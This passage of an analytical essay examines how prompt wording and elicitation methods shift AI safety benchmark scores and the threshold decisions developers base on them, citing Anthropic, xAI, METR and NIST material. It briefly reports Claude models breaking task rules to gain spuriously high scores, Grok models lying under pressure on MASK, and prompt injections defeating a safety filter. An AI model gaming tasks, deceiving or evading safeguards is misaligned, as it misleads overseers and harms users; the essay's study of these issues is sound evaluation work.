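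An evaluator can make the choice of prompts less arbitrary by fixing the set before seeing any scores and basing it on the people the test is about. One strange prompt also affects quantiles less than it affects the spread. For example, the few separators that GPT-4o handled badly greatly widened its spread but would hardly have moved its median.

### What evaluators should disclose

Official guidance increasingly treats the prompt as part of the measurement. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced that AI 800-2, the agency's draft guide to automated benchmark tests, was open for comment until 31 March 2026. The guide's practices are voluntary. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) lists the three stages it covers: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results.

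*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the NIST draft and gives more detailed advice on prompts. The network consists of the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, Britain and Japan. The paper treats prompt format as part of the evaluation protocol, along with the choice of questions and the scoring. It says that scoring should always be the same for every model, but that prompts may differ when the aim is to find each model's best performance. It also says that evaluators who adjust a prompt during testing should document every version, including what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. Finally, it warns that elicitation can overfit, which is the selection problem described above.

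The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to ask about the same ability in several ways, repeat tests with varied prompts, and use techniques such as worked examples consistently when comparing models. It also says that results may include error margins or confidence intervals. An interval could fit this description but cover only sampling error and not the variance across prompts, so a report should state which sources of uncertainty its interval includes.

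Disclosure practices still differ. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's ISED, attributes this to the different roles and interests of developers, outside evaluators, government agencies and independent researchers. Even a short record of the prompts tried would help readers. For example, if a developer reports the best score from 100 prompts on a 100-question test without a held-out set, a reader who knows both numbers can estimate how much of the score is due to luck.

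## How developers turn scores into safeguard decisions

A benchmark score leads to a safeguard only after someone compares it with a standard. Developers use three kinds of standard, and the same score, such as 58% on a virology exam, can lead to a different decision under each.

- Under a numeric trigger, the developer has named a benchmark and a score in advance, say 60%. The model falls 2 points short, so nothing happens.
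- Under a comparison, the standard is someone else's score. If human experts average 22%, the developer acts. If the previous model scored 59% and already has safeguards, the new one gets the same safeguards.
- Under an overall judgement, the exam is one piece of evidence among many, and the developer could decide either way.

The prompt matters differently in each case. A template that adds 2 points would set off the numeric trigger. Comparing two models with the same template cancels only part of its effect, because a format that suits one model may not suit the other. A comparison with human experts cancels none of it, because they don't read the exam the way a model does. An overall judgement depends less on any one prompt, but outsiders can't easily check it.

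Most developers describe their thresholds in words. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published policies of 12 companies, nine of which set capability thresholds. Microsoft calls its thresholds qualitative and says this gives it flexibility while the science is still young. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies that sign it to define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. Neither text names a benchmark or a score in the provisions that METR quotes, so developers choose the test and the prompt.

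### Numeric triggers

METR says that xAI and the coding-model developer Magic rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks in their policies, unlike most of the other companies. Even so, xAI's thresholds and metrics are not necessarily binding, since the company says it "may utilize" them.

METR has also drafted a stricter rule in *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template policy for developers whose models are well behind the leading ones. Such a developer can skip expensive safety testing as long as its model scores below a set threshold on every benchmark in two lists. The example list for general ability has MMLU, SimpleQA, the MATH problems and a programming test. The list for hazardous abilities has ProtocolQA, a second test of laboratory protocols, a test of finding security flaws in code and another programming test. If the model reaches any one threshold, the developer must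 test for the dangerous abilities themselves and add safeguards where it can't rule them out.

METR leaves the lines blank for each developer to fill in and gives reference scores as a guide. It advises setting the hazard lines well below the scores of both human experts and the leading models of early 2024.

| Test | Human expert (%) | OpenAI reasoning model (%) | GPT-4o (%) | Attempts per question |
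|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | 79 | 73.1 (o1-preview) | 57.4 | most common answer of 32 |
| BioLP-Bench | 38.4 | 33 (o1) | 20 | 1 |

The last column matters as much as the scores. Suppose a developer sets its ProtocolQA threshold a little below GPT-4o's 57.4% and then gives its own model one attempt per question. Taking the most common of many answers can add several points, so the developer's model would look weaker than it would under the method used for the reference score. A numeric threshold therefore has to specify the prompt, the number of attempts and the scoring method. The scores for the two reasoning models also come from versions with safety training, so refusals may have lowered them. That error is less worrying, because a lower reference score leads to a lower threshold, which the developer's model would reach sooner.

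Requiring a low score on every test makes false alarms more likely. If a harmless model had a 5% chance of crossing each of the eight lines by luck, and the results were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34

Real test results aren't independent. This makes a false alarm less likely than it would be if they were, but it also weakens the protection against missed abilities. For example, if the evaluator runs all eight tests with one unsuitable template, all eight scores may fall together.

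METR suggests that developers at the more demanding stage publish two numbers per benchmark. The first is an "early warning threshold", below which the developer is confident that the model lacks the dangerous ability. The second is a "hazardous capability indicator", the developer's best estimate of what a model with the ability would score. If these were 40% and 65%, a developer whose model scored 50% could not conclude either that the model lacks the ability or that it has it. A single cutoff would hide this uncertainty, because every score would fall on one side or the other.

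### Comparisons with people and earlier models

Many written thresholds are comparisons too, because they ask how much a model adds to what people could already do. The starting points differ.

| Developer and threshold | What the model could do | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | help novices create known biological or chemical threats | tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | help people with low to medium resources cause severe harm | no generative AI |
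| Anthropic, CB-2 | replace scarce experts in developing novel weapons | the best AI models of 2023 |

To measure this difference directly, a developer needs an uplift trial, in which some people attempt a task with the model's help and others without it. These trials are slow and expensive, so developers use exams as a substitute and compare the model's score with human experts' scores.

In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety report published with the model, Anthropic calls a result on the Virology Capabilities Test "notable" if the model matches the experts' average of 22.1%. Mythos 5.1 scored 58%, and its predecessor Mythos 5 and the smaller Claude Opus 5 also scored more than 30 points above the experts. The 22.1% indicator score therefore no longer distinguishes between recent models, although they could still score higher on the benchmark.

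For that, Anthropic has to compare the models with each other, and the testing software affects the comparison. The company had recently updated its code for the virology test so that it could set how long newer models think. It ran two models on both versions of the code.

| Model | Old code (%) | New code (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 59 | 55 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 56 | 59 |

The update reversed their order. The standard error on 322 questions is about 2.8 points, which supports Anthropic's view that these differences aren't meaningful. The change is also far too small to affect the comparison with human experts. But a rule such as "add safeguards if the new model beats the old one" would have led to opposite decisions before and after the update.

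Refusals also make an older model with strict safeguards a poor baseline, unless the evaluator can get a version that doesn't refuse. In SecureBio's tests, an unreleased model beat every other model the organisation had tested on the virology exam. On two further biology exams, after a correction for refusals, it beat all but Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4, which refuse between 35% and 90% of the questions. If a model answers only a tenth of an exam, the standard error of its corrected score is about three times as large as if it had answered every question.

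Developers also use comparisons with earlier models to decide how much to test a new one. Anthropic says it may leave out uplift trials and other costly work for models that don't push the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its risk assessment. This is sensible if the comparison is right. But if a poor prompt or too little thinking time makes the new model look no better than the old one, the developer may skip the tests that would have revealed the mistake.

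### What counted for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain a known type of weapon and use it to cause catastrophic damage. It has CB-2 capabilities if a well-funded team could use it to develop a novel weapon without recruiting one of the few hundred specialists in the world who could otherwise make that possible.

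For CB-1, Anthropic ran three automated evaluations on Mythos 5.1. Only the virology exam is multiple-choice. In the long-form tasks, the model has to plan every step of acquiring a pathogen, and in the DNA test it has to design fragments that get past synthetic DNA sellers' checks.

| Evaluation | Anthropic's line | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form virology, task 1 | above 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Long-form virology, task 2 | above 0.80 | 0.87 |
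| Virology Capabilities Test | 22.1% | 58% |
| DNA screening, low concern | all criteria met for 10 of 10 pathogens | 1 of 10 |

Mythos 5.1 passed the cutoff on the first long-form task by just one hundredth and fell far short on the DNA test. Neither result had much influence on the decision to apply safeguards. Anthropic plans to retire the DNA test because its grading can reject designs that might work and accept some that wouldn't. The company concluded only that the model "may" cross the CB-1 threshold, but it applied the safeguards anyway because the model is generally more capable than earlier ones that Anthropic already treats as having CB-1 capabilities.

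The card is not entirely clear about which version of the model produced these scores. Its summary says that all the evaluations ran on the final version, but a later passage says that several of the CB-1 scores come from an earlier helpful-only version, used because refusals would have lowered the results. Even that version occasionally refused or underperformed on biology tasks. Anthropic believes this didn't affect its conclusions, which is plausible for the virology exam, where the margin was very large and refusals could only have reduced it.

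For CB-2, people did most of the testing. Experts in biology, virology and chemical defence worked with the model on catastrophic scenarios and rated its help from 0 (no more useful than a textbook or web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, but a third gave it 0. Human ratings are therefore no more stable than exam scores, at least with so few raters. No expert has yet given any Anthropic model a 4.

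In another exercise, five biologists with doctorates each worked with a specialist in language models. Each team had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an imaginary engineered fungus. Two of the teams included experts in plant disease. They scored slightly higher than the other three, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best non-expert team beat one expert team on every measure. Seven of the nine participants who gave a rating thought the task would have been impossible without the model. This is the most worrying result of the human tests, but there were only five teams, and none worked without the model for comparison.

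Anthropic nevertheless decided that Mythos 5.1 does not reach CB-2. It gave four reasons, none of them an exam score: the model rarely has new ideas, shows poor strategic judgement, misjudges how reliable its own technical claims are, and makes mistakes that only an expert would catch. MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed the public evidence, points out that the verdict depends mostly on how the model failed in these human-run tests.

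Testing with people makes the results less dependent on a single prompt, because each expert writes their own questions, follows up on the answers and challenges weak ones. Participants reported that the model kept returning to the same design however they prompted it, which suggests a real limit in the model. But a group of Anthropic's science fellows found that they needed their own subject knowledge to phrase questions that brought out useful information, so a beginner might get less from the same model and a better-informed attacker might get more.

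The verdict on Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, relied heavily on this earlier work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. Across the evaluations, Opus 5.5 differed "only modestly" from Mythos 5.1, and it didn't improve on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Because this judgement rests on a comparison with Mythos 5.1, any error in the verdict on that model would probably carry over to Opus 5.5.

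Outside testers can check part of such a verdict. METR (2026) had ten working days of access to Opus 5.5 and used five difficult tasks to study whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. Anthropic describes METR's findings as consistent with its own conclusion that the model doesn't cross the company's threshold for automated research. But METR says it did not set out to verify compliance with any particular threshold, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

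Similar scores don't always lead to similar safeguards. In July 2026 Anthropic released Opus 5 with lighter restrictions on biology than Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, asked why Fable 5 needed stricter ones if Opus 5 was marginally better at virology. Anthropic's answer was that Opus 5 had other weaknesses, such as spending effort on needless checks of its own work. The updated code has since put Mythos 5 ahead on the virology exam, but a difference of 3 or 4 points in either direction could hardly have justified the decision. Mowshowitz also complains that the tests of autonomous work are saturated and that Anthropic is "going on vibes". Overall judgements like Anthropic's take in more evidence than an exam score, but people usually object to them because a reader can't work out what result would have changed the decision.

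### How Anthropic moved away from fixed tests

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began in 2023 with fixed rules that matched each capability level with a set of safeguards called an AI Safety Level (ASL). The company specified the tests beforehand, and its board had to approve them.

According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in October 2024 the company stopped relying on tests chosen in advance and instead required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It explained that fixed tests could miss new risks or indicate danger too early, and that its best tests changed so often that board approval for each one was impractical.

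A complete rewrite followed in February 2026. In its announcement, Anthropic admitted that capability levels had turned out to be "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its main example was biology. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the result was still unclear, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time it ended.

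As Li and colleagues said of WMDP, such exams are mainly useful for reassurance. Most quick biology tests can no longer provide that reassurance for the leading models of 2026, and choosing a better prompt template can't restore it.

Anthropic gave two other reasons, both unrelated to measurement. It said that governments had been slow to act on AI safety and that no company could provide the strongest safeguards alone. It cited the research organisation RAND, which had reported that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers is not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

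The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. For future capability levels, it replaces the lists of required safeguards with a requirement for a "strong argument" that the risk is under control. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report on its models, the evidence about them and its safeguards. It has also narrowed its promise to delay development. It now promises to delay if it is clearly ahead of its competitors, but only until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It also promises to delay if all competitors with similarly powerful models have strong safety measures of their own. The company says it may pause in other circumstances too, but it doesn't commit to that.

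By July 2026, four revisions had followed, and three of them changed or clarified a threshold. The threshold for automated AI research includes a number, but it is for the speed of progress, not a benchmark score. One way to reach it is for AI to double the pace at which models improve. If models normally become 9 times as powerful in a year, measured by computing power and better algorithms together, doubling the pace would make them 81 times as powerful in a year, which would normally take two. Anthropic admits that this threshold has been difficult to turn into something it can measure. Replacing benchmark scores with a quantity closer to the real danger makes prompt wording less important, but it creates new disagreements about what would have happened without AI.

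### Safety buffers

A developer that waits to act until a model reaches a threshold may be too late, because the measurement could be wrong or the model could improve after the test. A safety buffer is a gap the developer leaves between the threshold and the point where it acts.

Anthropic's 2023 policy had a buffer of 6× in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. The tests had to trigger a warning while a model's effective compute was still one-sixth of the dangerous level.

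To apply such a buffer to an exam, a developer has to convert it into points. Suppose that each doubling of effective compute adds 5 points to the score. A factor of six is about 2.6 doublings (log₂ 6), so the indicator score should be about 13 points below the score expected at the threshold. A template that lowers the model's score by 5 points would then use up almost two fifths of the buffer before any further training. The 6× figure was meant to cover progress between tests, so a developer that also used it to cover prompt effects would be counting the same buffer twice.

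The conversion is the weak point because scores don't rise steadily. They level off near the top of a benchmark and sometimes jump. In its template, METR asks developers to estimate from their own smaller models how much more computing power it would take to cross each threshold. Anthropic dropped its fixed buffer in October 2024, saying that evaluation science was not mature enough to predict how large the buffer should be. It now informally estimates how further training and research will affect a model's performance.

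Frequent testing is another kind of buffer because it leaves less time for unseen progress. The 2024 policy required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of other improvements. METR's template uses almost the same intervals.

Developers can also leave a margin in the safeguards. Anthropic set the cybersecurity safeguards on Opus 5.5 to block more than it thinks necessary in the long run. This is temporary protection against jailbreaks while Anthropic works on reducing the number of harmless requests the safeguards block. Such a margin still gives some protection if the capability score was too low.

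### When a developer can't rule out a danger

When a score is neither clearly safe nor clearly dangerous, the decision depends on whether the developer's policy requires evidence that the model has a dangerous ability or evidence that it doesn't. Amazon says it will apply safeguards when evaluations "demonstrate" that a model has crossed a threshold. Read literally, that wording would leave a model without safeguards if its results were unclear. METR's template instead requires safeguards unless the developer has reasonably strong evidence that the model lacks the ability.

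Suppose a model scores between 45% and 62% depending on the template, and the developer believes that a dangerous model would score at least 55%. The danger is then neither proven beyond doubt nor ruled out. The wide range is a reason to wait under Amazon's wording and a reason to act under METR's. A developer that has to prove safety therefore has less to gain from running only the template that gives the lowest score, provided that someone checks which templates it tried.

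Anthropic first activated its stronger ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. According to the model's *System card* (2025), Anthropic used uplift trials, expert testing, several virology and biology exams and other tasks, and could not rule out that the model could give the kind of help with weapons that these safeguards are meant to prevent. The safeguards included classifiers that block dangerous questions and answers, and protection against theft of the model.

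Anthropic's later, more capable models inherit the CB-1 label from this decision, so the company sometimes spends less time discussing whether a new model really crosses the threshold. A higher or lower exam score can hardly change the outcome for these models, because the safeguards are already on.

The same pattern has begun at the next level, CB-2. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 fell short of it, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and warned that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It put Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 below the threshold but still restricted their use for biology research that could be used for good or harm. A reader who looks only at the threshold decisions, and not at the safeguards, will therefore underestimate how cautious the company was.

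Under OpenAI's framework, the timing of a decision also matters. At the High level, a model needs security controls during development and safeguards against misuse before release. At the Critical level, which covers unprecedented dangers, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. Evaluators looking for Critical abilities must therefore test unfinished versions. These may not yet follow instructions well, so the format errors and sensitivity to worked examples described earlier could be worse than in the final version.

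Precaution has drawbacks. Strict classifiers block legitimate research and even ordinary exam questions, as happened to Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond. One safeguard decision can therefore distort the scores that outsiders use to judge the next. Anthropic also notes that a company that acts because it is unsure has a weak case for persuading other companies and governments to do the same.

### What the frameworks require of elicitation

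All of these rules depend on good elicitation, but in METR's comparison a commitment to it was the least common of the nine elements.

| Element | Policies that include it (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on release | 12 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| When and how often to test | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Elicitation of full capabilities | 7 |

The seven companies are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42, Microsoft and Amazon. xAI and Magic are not among them, although their policies rely most on benchmark numbers. This is unfortunate because a numeric trigger is more sensitive than an overall judgement to how the evaluator asked the questions.

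METR's count includes Anthropic's policy as it stood in 2025, but the company's commitments have become less specific. The 2023 version set aside 1% of computing power for elicitation. In 2024 Anthropic replaced this figure with a general requirement to match the effort it expected from attackers, and in the same month it disclosed that some of its tests had left out basic techniques. Version 3.4 mentions elicitation only in its change log. In the main text, Anthropic promises "significant effort" to investigate the case for risk, with capability evaluations as an example. The fixed percentage was a crude measure, since a team can waste a lot of computing power on bad prompts, but outsiders could have checked it.

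METR's template is stricter about the second stage of testing than the first. In the first stage, developers use inexpensive exams to decide whether a model might be dangerous, and they "may" use step-by-step reasoning and repeated attempts where appropriate. If it might be, they must then show that the model can't do a dangerous task even with further training, suitable tools and the most effective prompting. A weak prompt in the first stage could therefore keep a model from reaching the second. Under the template, developers who include tests of longer tasks should also try several set-ups and read the transcripts for simple failures, and doing the same would help on exams.

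Neither Anthropic's version 3.4 nor METR's template requires an evaluator to vary the persona or the question template. A promise to bring out a model's full capabilities concerns its highest score, so a developer could keep it with one very good prompt, but would have to try others to know how good that prompt was. Neither document specifies how many prompts the developer should try or whether it should report the scores it rejected.

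## When prompt variation can change a threshold decision

A prompt that moves a score by 3 points can change a developer's decision if the score is 2 points from the threshold for acting, but not if it is 30 points away. To judge whether a safeguard decision is at risk, an evaluator therefore has to compare the spreads in the earlier experiments with the score's distance from the threshold.

Manufacturers have a similar problem when they approve a production process by checking a sample of parts against a fixed limit. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) points out that a process whose true quality is exactly at the limit is about as likely to pass as to fail. *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* (2026) finds that verdicts are unstable only in a narrow band around the limit, and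 that the instability depends on the distance from the limit divided by the noise. A factory can reduce the noise by measuring more parts, but adding questions to a benchmark doesn't reduce the effect of the prompt.

### A margin of 3 points and a margin of 20

In a hypothetical case, a developer will add safeguards if a model scores at least 70% on a chemistry exam of about 400 questions. The model's average score across all reasonable prompts, with unlimited questions, would be 67%. The sampling error is 2.3 points, as it would be on WMDP chemistry. The standard deviation between prompts is 2.7 points, which is half the gap between the conscientious and careless personalities' scores on that benchmark.

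The evaluator picks one prompt at random and runs the exam once. With sampling error alone, the line is 3 / 2.3 = 1.3 standard errors away, and the model has about a 10% chance of crossing it. Adding the variation between prompts gives a total error of

√(2.3² + 2.7²) ≈ 3.5 points

The threshold is then 0.85 standard errors away, and the chance of crossing it doubles to about 20%. The next table shows the same calculation for other margins.

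| Margin below the line (points) | Chance of crossing, sampling error only | Chance of crossing, both sources |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 33% | 39% |
| 3 | 10% | 20% |
| 5 | 1.5% | 8% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 0.2% |

The calculation assumes that both errors follow a bell curve, that they are independent, and that the evaluator didn't choose the prompt because of its score. It also treats the threshold as exact. If the threshold is a human expert score, it has its own error, which makes the decision even less certain.

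Now suppose the evaluator tries ten independent prompts and keeps the best. The highest of their true scores should be about 67 + 1.54 × 2.7, or 71%, and there is roughly a 76% chance that at least one of the ten has a true score above 70%. The model's average score is below the 70% threshold but its best score is probably above it, so the developer has to say in advance which score the threshold applies to.

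Prompt variation is very unlikely to change the decision when a model's average score is 20 points below the threshold. If the average is 50% and the threshold is 70%, the chance of one test reaching the threshold is less than one in ten million, and the best of 100 prompts would be expected to reach only 57%.

Those odds are too optimistic, because real prompt effects include outliers that a bell curve doesn't allow for. On exams, most of these outliers have lowered scores. In the separator experiment, for example, putting a question mark between the examples roughly halved GPT-4o's usual MMLU score. One bad format could therefore drop a model from 20 points above the line to below it, while a good format is much less likely to raise a model enough to cross the line from 20 points below.

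### A 70% line on WMDP chemistry

In the personality experiment, GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick together averaged 73.6% on WMDP chemistry with the conscientious personality and 68.2% with the careless one. A 70% threshold would fall between these two averages, even though the models were the same.

Bowen and colleagues offered their 60% limit only as an illustration, and no developer is known to use it. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) lists WMDP among its benchmarks but doesn't set a score for it.

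The models also differed in ways the pooled averages don't show. In the four sets of repeat tests, GPT-4.1 scored between 70.9% and 71.8% with the conscientious personality and between 57.0% and 69.0% with the careless one, so switching personalities would have moved it across the threshold in all four. In the separate comparison with a neutral prompt, it scored even lower with the careless personality, at 54.1%. Llama 4 Maverick's scores, calculated from the pooled averages, were about 76% with the conscientious personality and 71% with the careless one, so on average it would have stayed above the threshold.

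GPT-4.1's result also depends on where the threshold is set. When the researchers reordered the adjectives, its two scores were 71.6% and 69.0%, a gap that sampling error could produce on 408 questions. If the threshold were 60%, GPT-4.1 would have fallen below it only with the original wording of the careless personality.

### Published scores close to a line

There is no known published case of a developer reversing a threshold decision after changing a prompt. But developers have published several results very close to their thresholds.

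| Model | Test | Result | Line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | AI research tasks | 0.604 | 0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | hard programming problems | 21 of 45 | more than half |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | virology uplift trial | 1.97 times the control group's score | more than 2 times |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | long-form virology, task 1 | 0.81 | above 0.80 |
| Grok 4.1 | dishonesty under pressure | 49% | below 50% |

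None of these tests is a multiple-choice exam, but the comparison of margin with noise works the same way.

The three results for Opus 4.5 come from the system card Anthropic published with the model in 2025. On the AI research tasks, a score below 0.6 would have helped rule out that the model could do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Opus 4.5 exceeded that threshold by 0.004, so a slightly worse prompt could have kept it below. The final decision would probably have been the same, because Anthropic concluded despite the score that the model lacked this ability. Anthropic based this conclusion partly on a survey of 18 employees who used the model heavily. Half said it had at least doubled their productivity, but none thought it could fully replace such a researcher.

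Keeping the model at its existing safety level was a close decision. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.5* calls it "a non-trivial decision" and adds that Anthropic expected to treat future models as if they had crossed the autonomy threshold.

On the programming test, Opus 4.5 would have crossed the threshold by solving two more problems. With 45 problems, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, more than twice the gap between its score and the threshold. Crossing the threshold would have changed little, because Anthropic already applied the security measures linked to it.

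In the virology trial, experts with doctorates planned how to reconstruct a difficult virus, some with the model's help and some with only the internet. The assisted group averaged 0.668, short of the roughly 0.678 needed to double the other group's score. Anthropic had said beforehand that doubling would be an important signal of growing ability, but had not said it would automatically lead to new safeguards.

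Two other results in the card show how the method can move a score over a threshold. In one task, the model had to write software that helped a weaker model do better on a text-based problem. Its average score was below the task's threshold of 0.9, but Anthropic counted its best attempt, which scored 0.975.

The other involves the elicitation software, which repeatedly prompted the model to consider whether it could do more. On two versions of a task about speeding up code, this often led recent Claude models to break the task's rules, and the grading program didn't reject the results. Anthropic called these "spuriously high scores" and no longer considers either version reliable. This is the closest published example of a prompt creating a false alarm, and Anthropic noticed it before it affected a decision.

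Anthropic made the opposite mistake in some of its 2024 tests by leaving out step-by-step reasoning. ConductAtlas, which records company policies, quotes another admission from the same review, that the evaluations in one domain were not explicitly designed to establish the sixfold safety buffer. A developer that hasn't measured its buffer can't show that it was large enough to make up for a weak prompt.

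### xAI's limits and the system prompt

xAI has two numeric conditions for releasing a model. The model's dishonesty rate must be below 1 in 2 on a benchmark called MASK, and the system must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions from an internal set about biology and chemistry. Both measure behaviour and safeguards instead of knowledge, so here a lower number is better.

MASK has 1,000 questions. The evaluator puts the model in a situation that rewards lying, then asks separately what it believes, and counts a lie if the two answers conflict. According to xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), the version that reasons before answering was dishonest 49% of the time. The standard error is about 1.6 points, too large to tell from this test whether the true rate was above or below 50%.

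xAI ran the test with the system prompt used in its products. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) says that adding such a prompt to the earlier model "sharply reduces" deception, but gives no score without it. If the prompt lowered Grok 4.1's rate by even a point or two, the model would have reached the limit without it.

This doesn't make the result misleading for the product, because the limit applies to the deployed system, which includes the system prompt. The result is weaker evidence of how the model would behave with a different system prompt. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that the later model cooperated with misuse in 18% of cases when acting as an agent, and in 32% when testers overrode the system prompt.

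xAI's second condition is even more sensitive to the prompt. Grok 4.1 had a filter to catch restricted questions before the model answered them. It missed 3% of those about biology, but 20% when the testers added a prompt injection, which is text meant to override the system's instructions. For chemistry, the rate rose from 0% to 12%. In both subjects, a change of prompt takes the filter from one side of the 5% limit to the other.

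xAI didn't break its own rule by releasing the model, as far as these figures show. The model may still refuse a question that the filter misses, and xAI doesn't say that the limit covers prompt injections. However, someone seeking restricted information would be free to use one.

Ordinary mistakes can also affect such results. In the Grok 4.1 card, xAI acknowledged that earlier cards had reported refusals for English prompts only, although the tests were supposed to cover several languages. In August 2026, five days after the original date of its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), xAI corrected a set of results that included MASK.

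### A testable concern

*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviews 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety. Ulurmak and Kurban conclude that the large effects of prompt format that Sclar and colleagues found on ordinary benchmarks motivate "a testable concern rather than a demonstrated effect" for safety evaluation.

Ulurmak and Kurban's view now seems slightly too cautious about scores. The personality experiment changed results on WMDP, and Zhang changed the measured rate of harmful replies by rewording the grader's instructions. But Ulurmak and Kurban are right about decisions, since nobody has shown that a different prompt would have led a developer to apply different safeguards.

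The lack of known cases where a different prompt would have reversed a decision is weak evidence that there are none. Readers can recognise such a case only if the developer publishes both the threshold and the scores under other prompts, and few developers do. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, which found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A developer could check for reversals by rerunning a past evaluation with 20 reasonable prompt templates and counting how many would have led to a different decision.

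### Why a low score proves less than a high one

The calculation so far treats the 67% model as safely below the threshold, so any score above the threshold is an error. That is correct if the threshold applies to the average prompt. If it applies to the best score an attacker could get, the relevant score is about 71%, and 80% of single tests with a random prompt would wrongly place the model below the threshold.

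For misuse, the best score is more relevant because the attacker chooses the prompt and can leave out a persona that makes the model careless.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a way to calculate the difference between the two kinds of result. Her subject is red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful replies. She argues that the rate they observe doesn't belong to the model alone, because it also depends on the procedure, the scoring rule and the kind of attacker the test imagines. A result should change our beliefs according to how much more likely it is if the model is dangerous than if it isn't:

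odds after the test = odds before × (chance of the result if dangerous / chance of the result if not)

Suppose we give an exam to a model that we think is equally likely to have or lack a dangerous ability. If the model has the ability, it gets a high score 90% of the time with a strong prompt, but only 30% of the time with a weak one. If it lacks the ability, it gets a high score 5% of the time with either prompt.

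| Prompt | Probability of the ability after a high score | Probability of the ability after a low score |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 95% | 10% |
| Weak | 86% | 42% |

A high score is informative with either prompt. A low score is informative with the strong prompt, but with the weak one it lowers the probability only from 50% to 42%. If ten weak prompts failed independently, the probability would fall to about 5%. But if all ten failed for the same reason, such as a format the model can't follow, it would still be 42%.

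Kaur thinks reassuring results have some value. She compares getting no harmful replies on 520 prompts with getting a single harmful reply. The clean result is stronger evidence for deciding whether a model misbehaves on 1% of prompts or 0.5%. But if the harm is much rarer, even a large clean test provides very little evidence.

An attacker usually has no answer key, so they can't choose prompts as well as an evaluator, who has one and can see which of 100 prompts scores highest. The attacker can't easily tell which of two confident answers about a chemical reaction is right. They can spot refusals, unreadable replies and low-effort answers, so they would avoid the prompts that hurt performance most. But they would find it harder to gain the last 2 or 3 points that separate a good prompt from the best one. The score they could realistically get is therefore probably a little below the evaluator's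 maximum.

### Why crossing a line may be a false alarm

The main objection is that exam scores are weak evidence of real-world harm. A model can answer 71% of chemistry questions and still be unable to help anyone make a weapon, because the work also takes equipment, materials and practical skill. xAI says of Grok 4 that a high score shows greater capability to enable weapons development, "not necessarily increased risk". Li and colleagues said much the same about WMDP.

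Some thresholds may have little to do with catastrophic risk, even when measured perfectly. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the MASK benchmark has almost nothing to do with the risk of catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues harmful goals of its own. On that view, it hardly matters whether Grok 4.1's true dishonesty rate was 49% or 51%.

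This objection is a good reason not to treat crossing a threshold as proof of danger. It is a weaker reason to ignore prompt effects, because a developer that relies on low scores for reassurance still needs them to be accurate. The difficulty is that reducing false alarms makes developers more likely to miss a real danger, and vice versa.

Suppose the developer in the hypothetical case wants at most a 5% chance of missing a model whose true average is 70%. With a total error of 3.5 points, it would have to act on any score above about 64%. The model with a true average of 67% would then trigger the safeguards almost four times in five. The developer could reduce the error by averaging over more prompts and using more questions, or it could use the exam only to decide which models need closer study. In the second case, false alarms would do much less harm, because they would lead to more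 testing instead of a restricted product.

### What changes when exams are saturated

Many published scores are now so far above their comparison points that no ordinary prompt could change the result of the comparison. Grok 4.20 scored 90% on WMDP chemistry, and xAI lists the human baseline as 43%. If Grok lost 19 points, as GPT-4.1 did under the careless personality, it would still score 71%.

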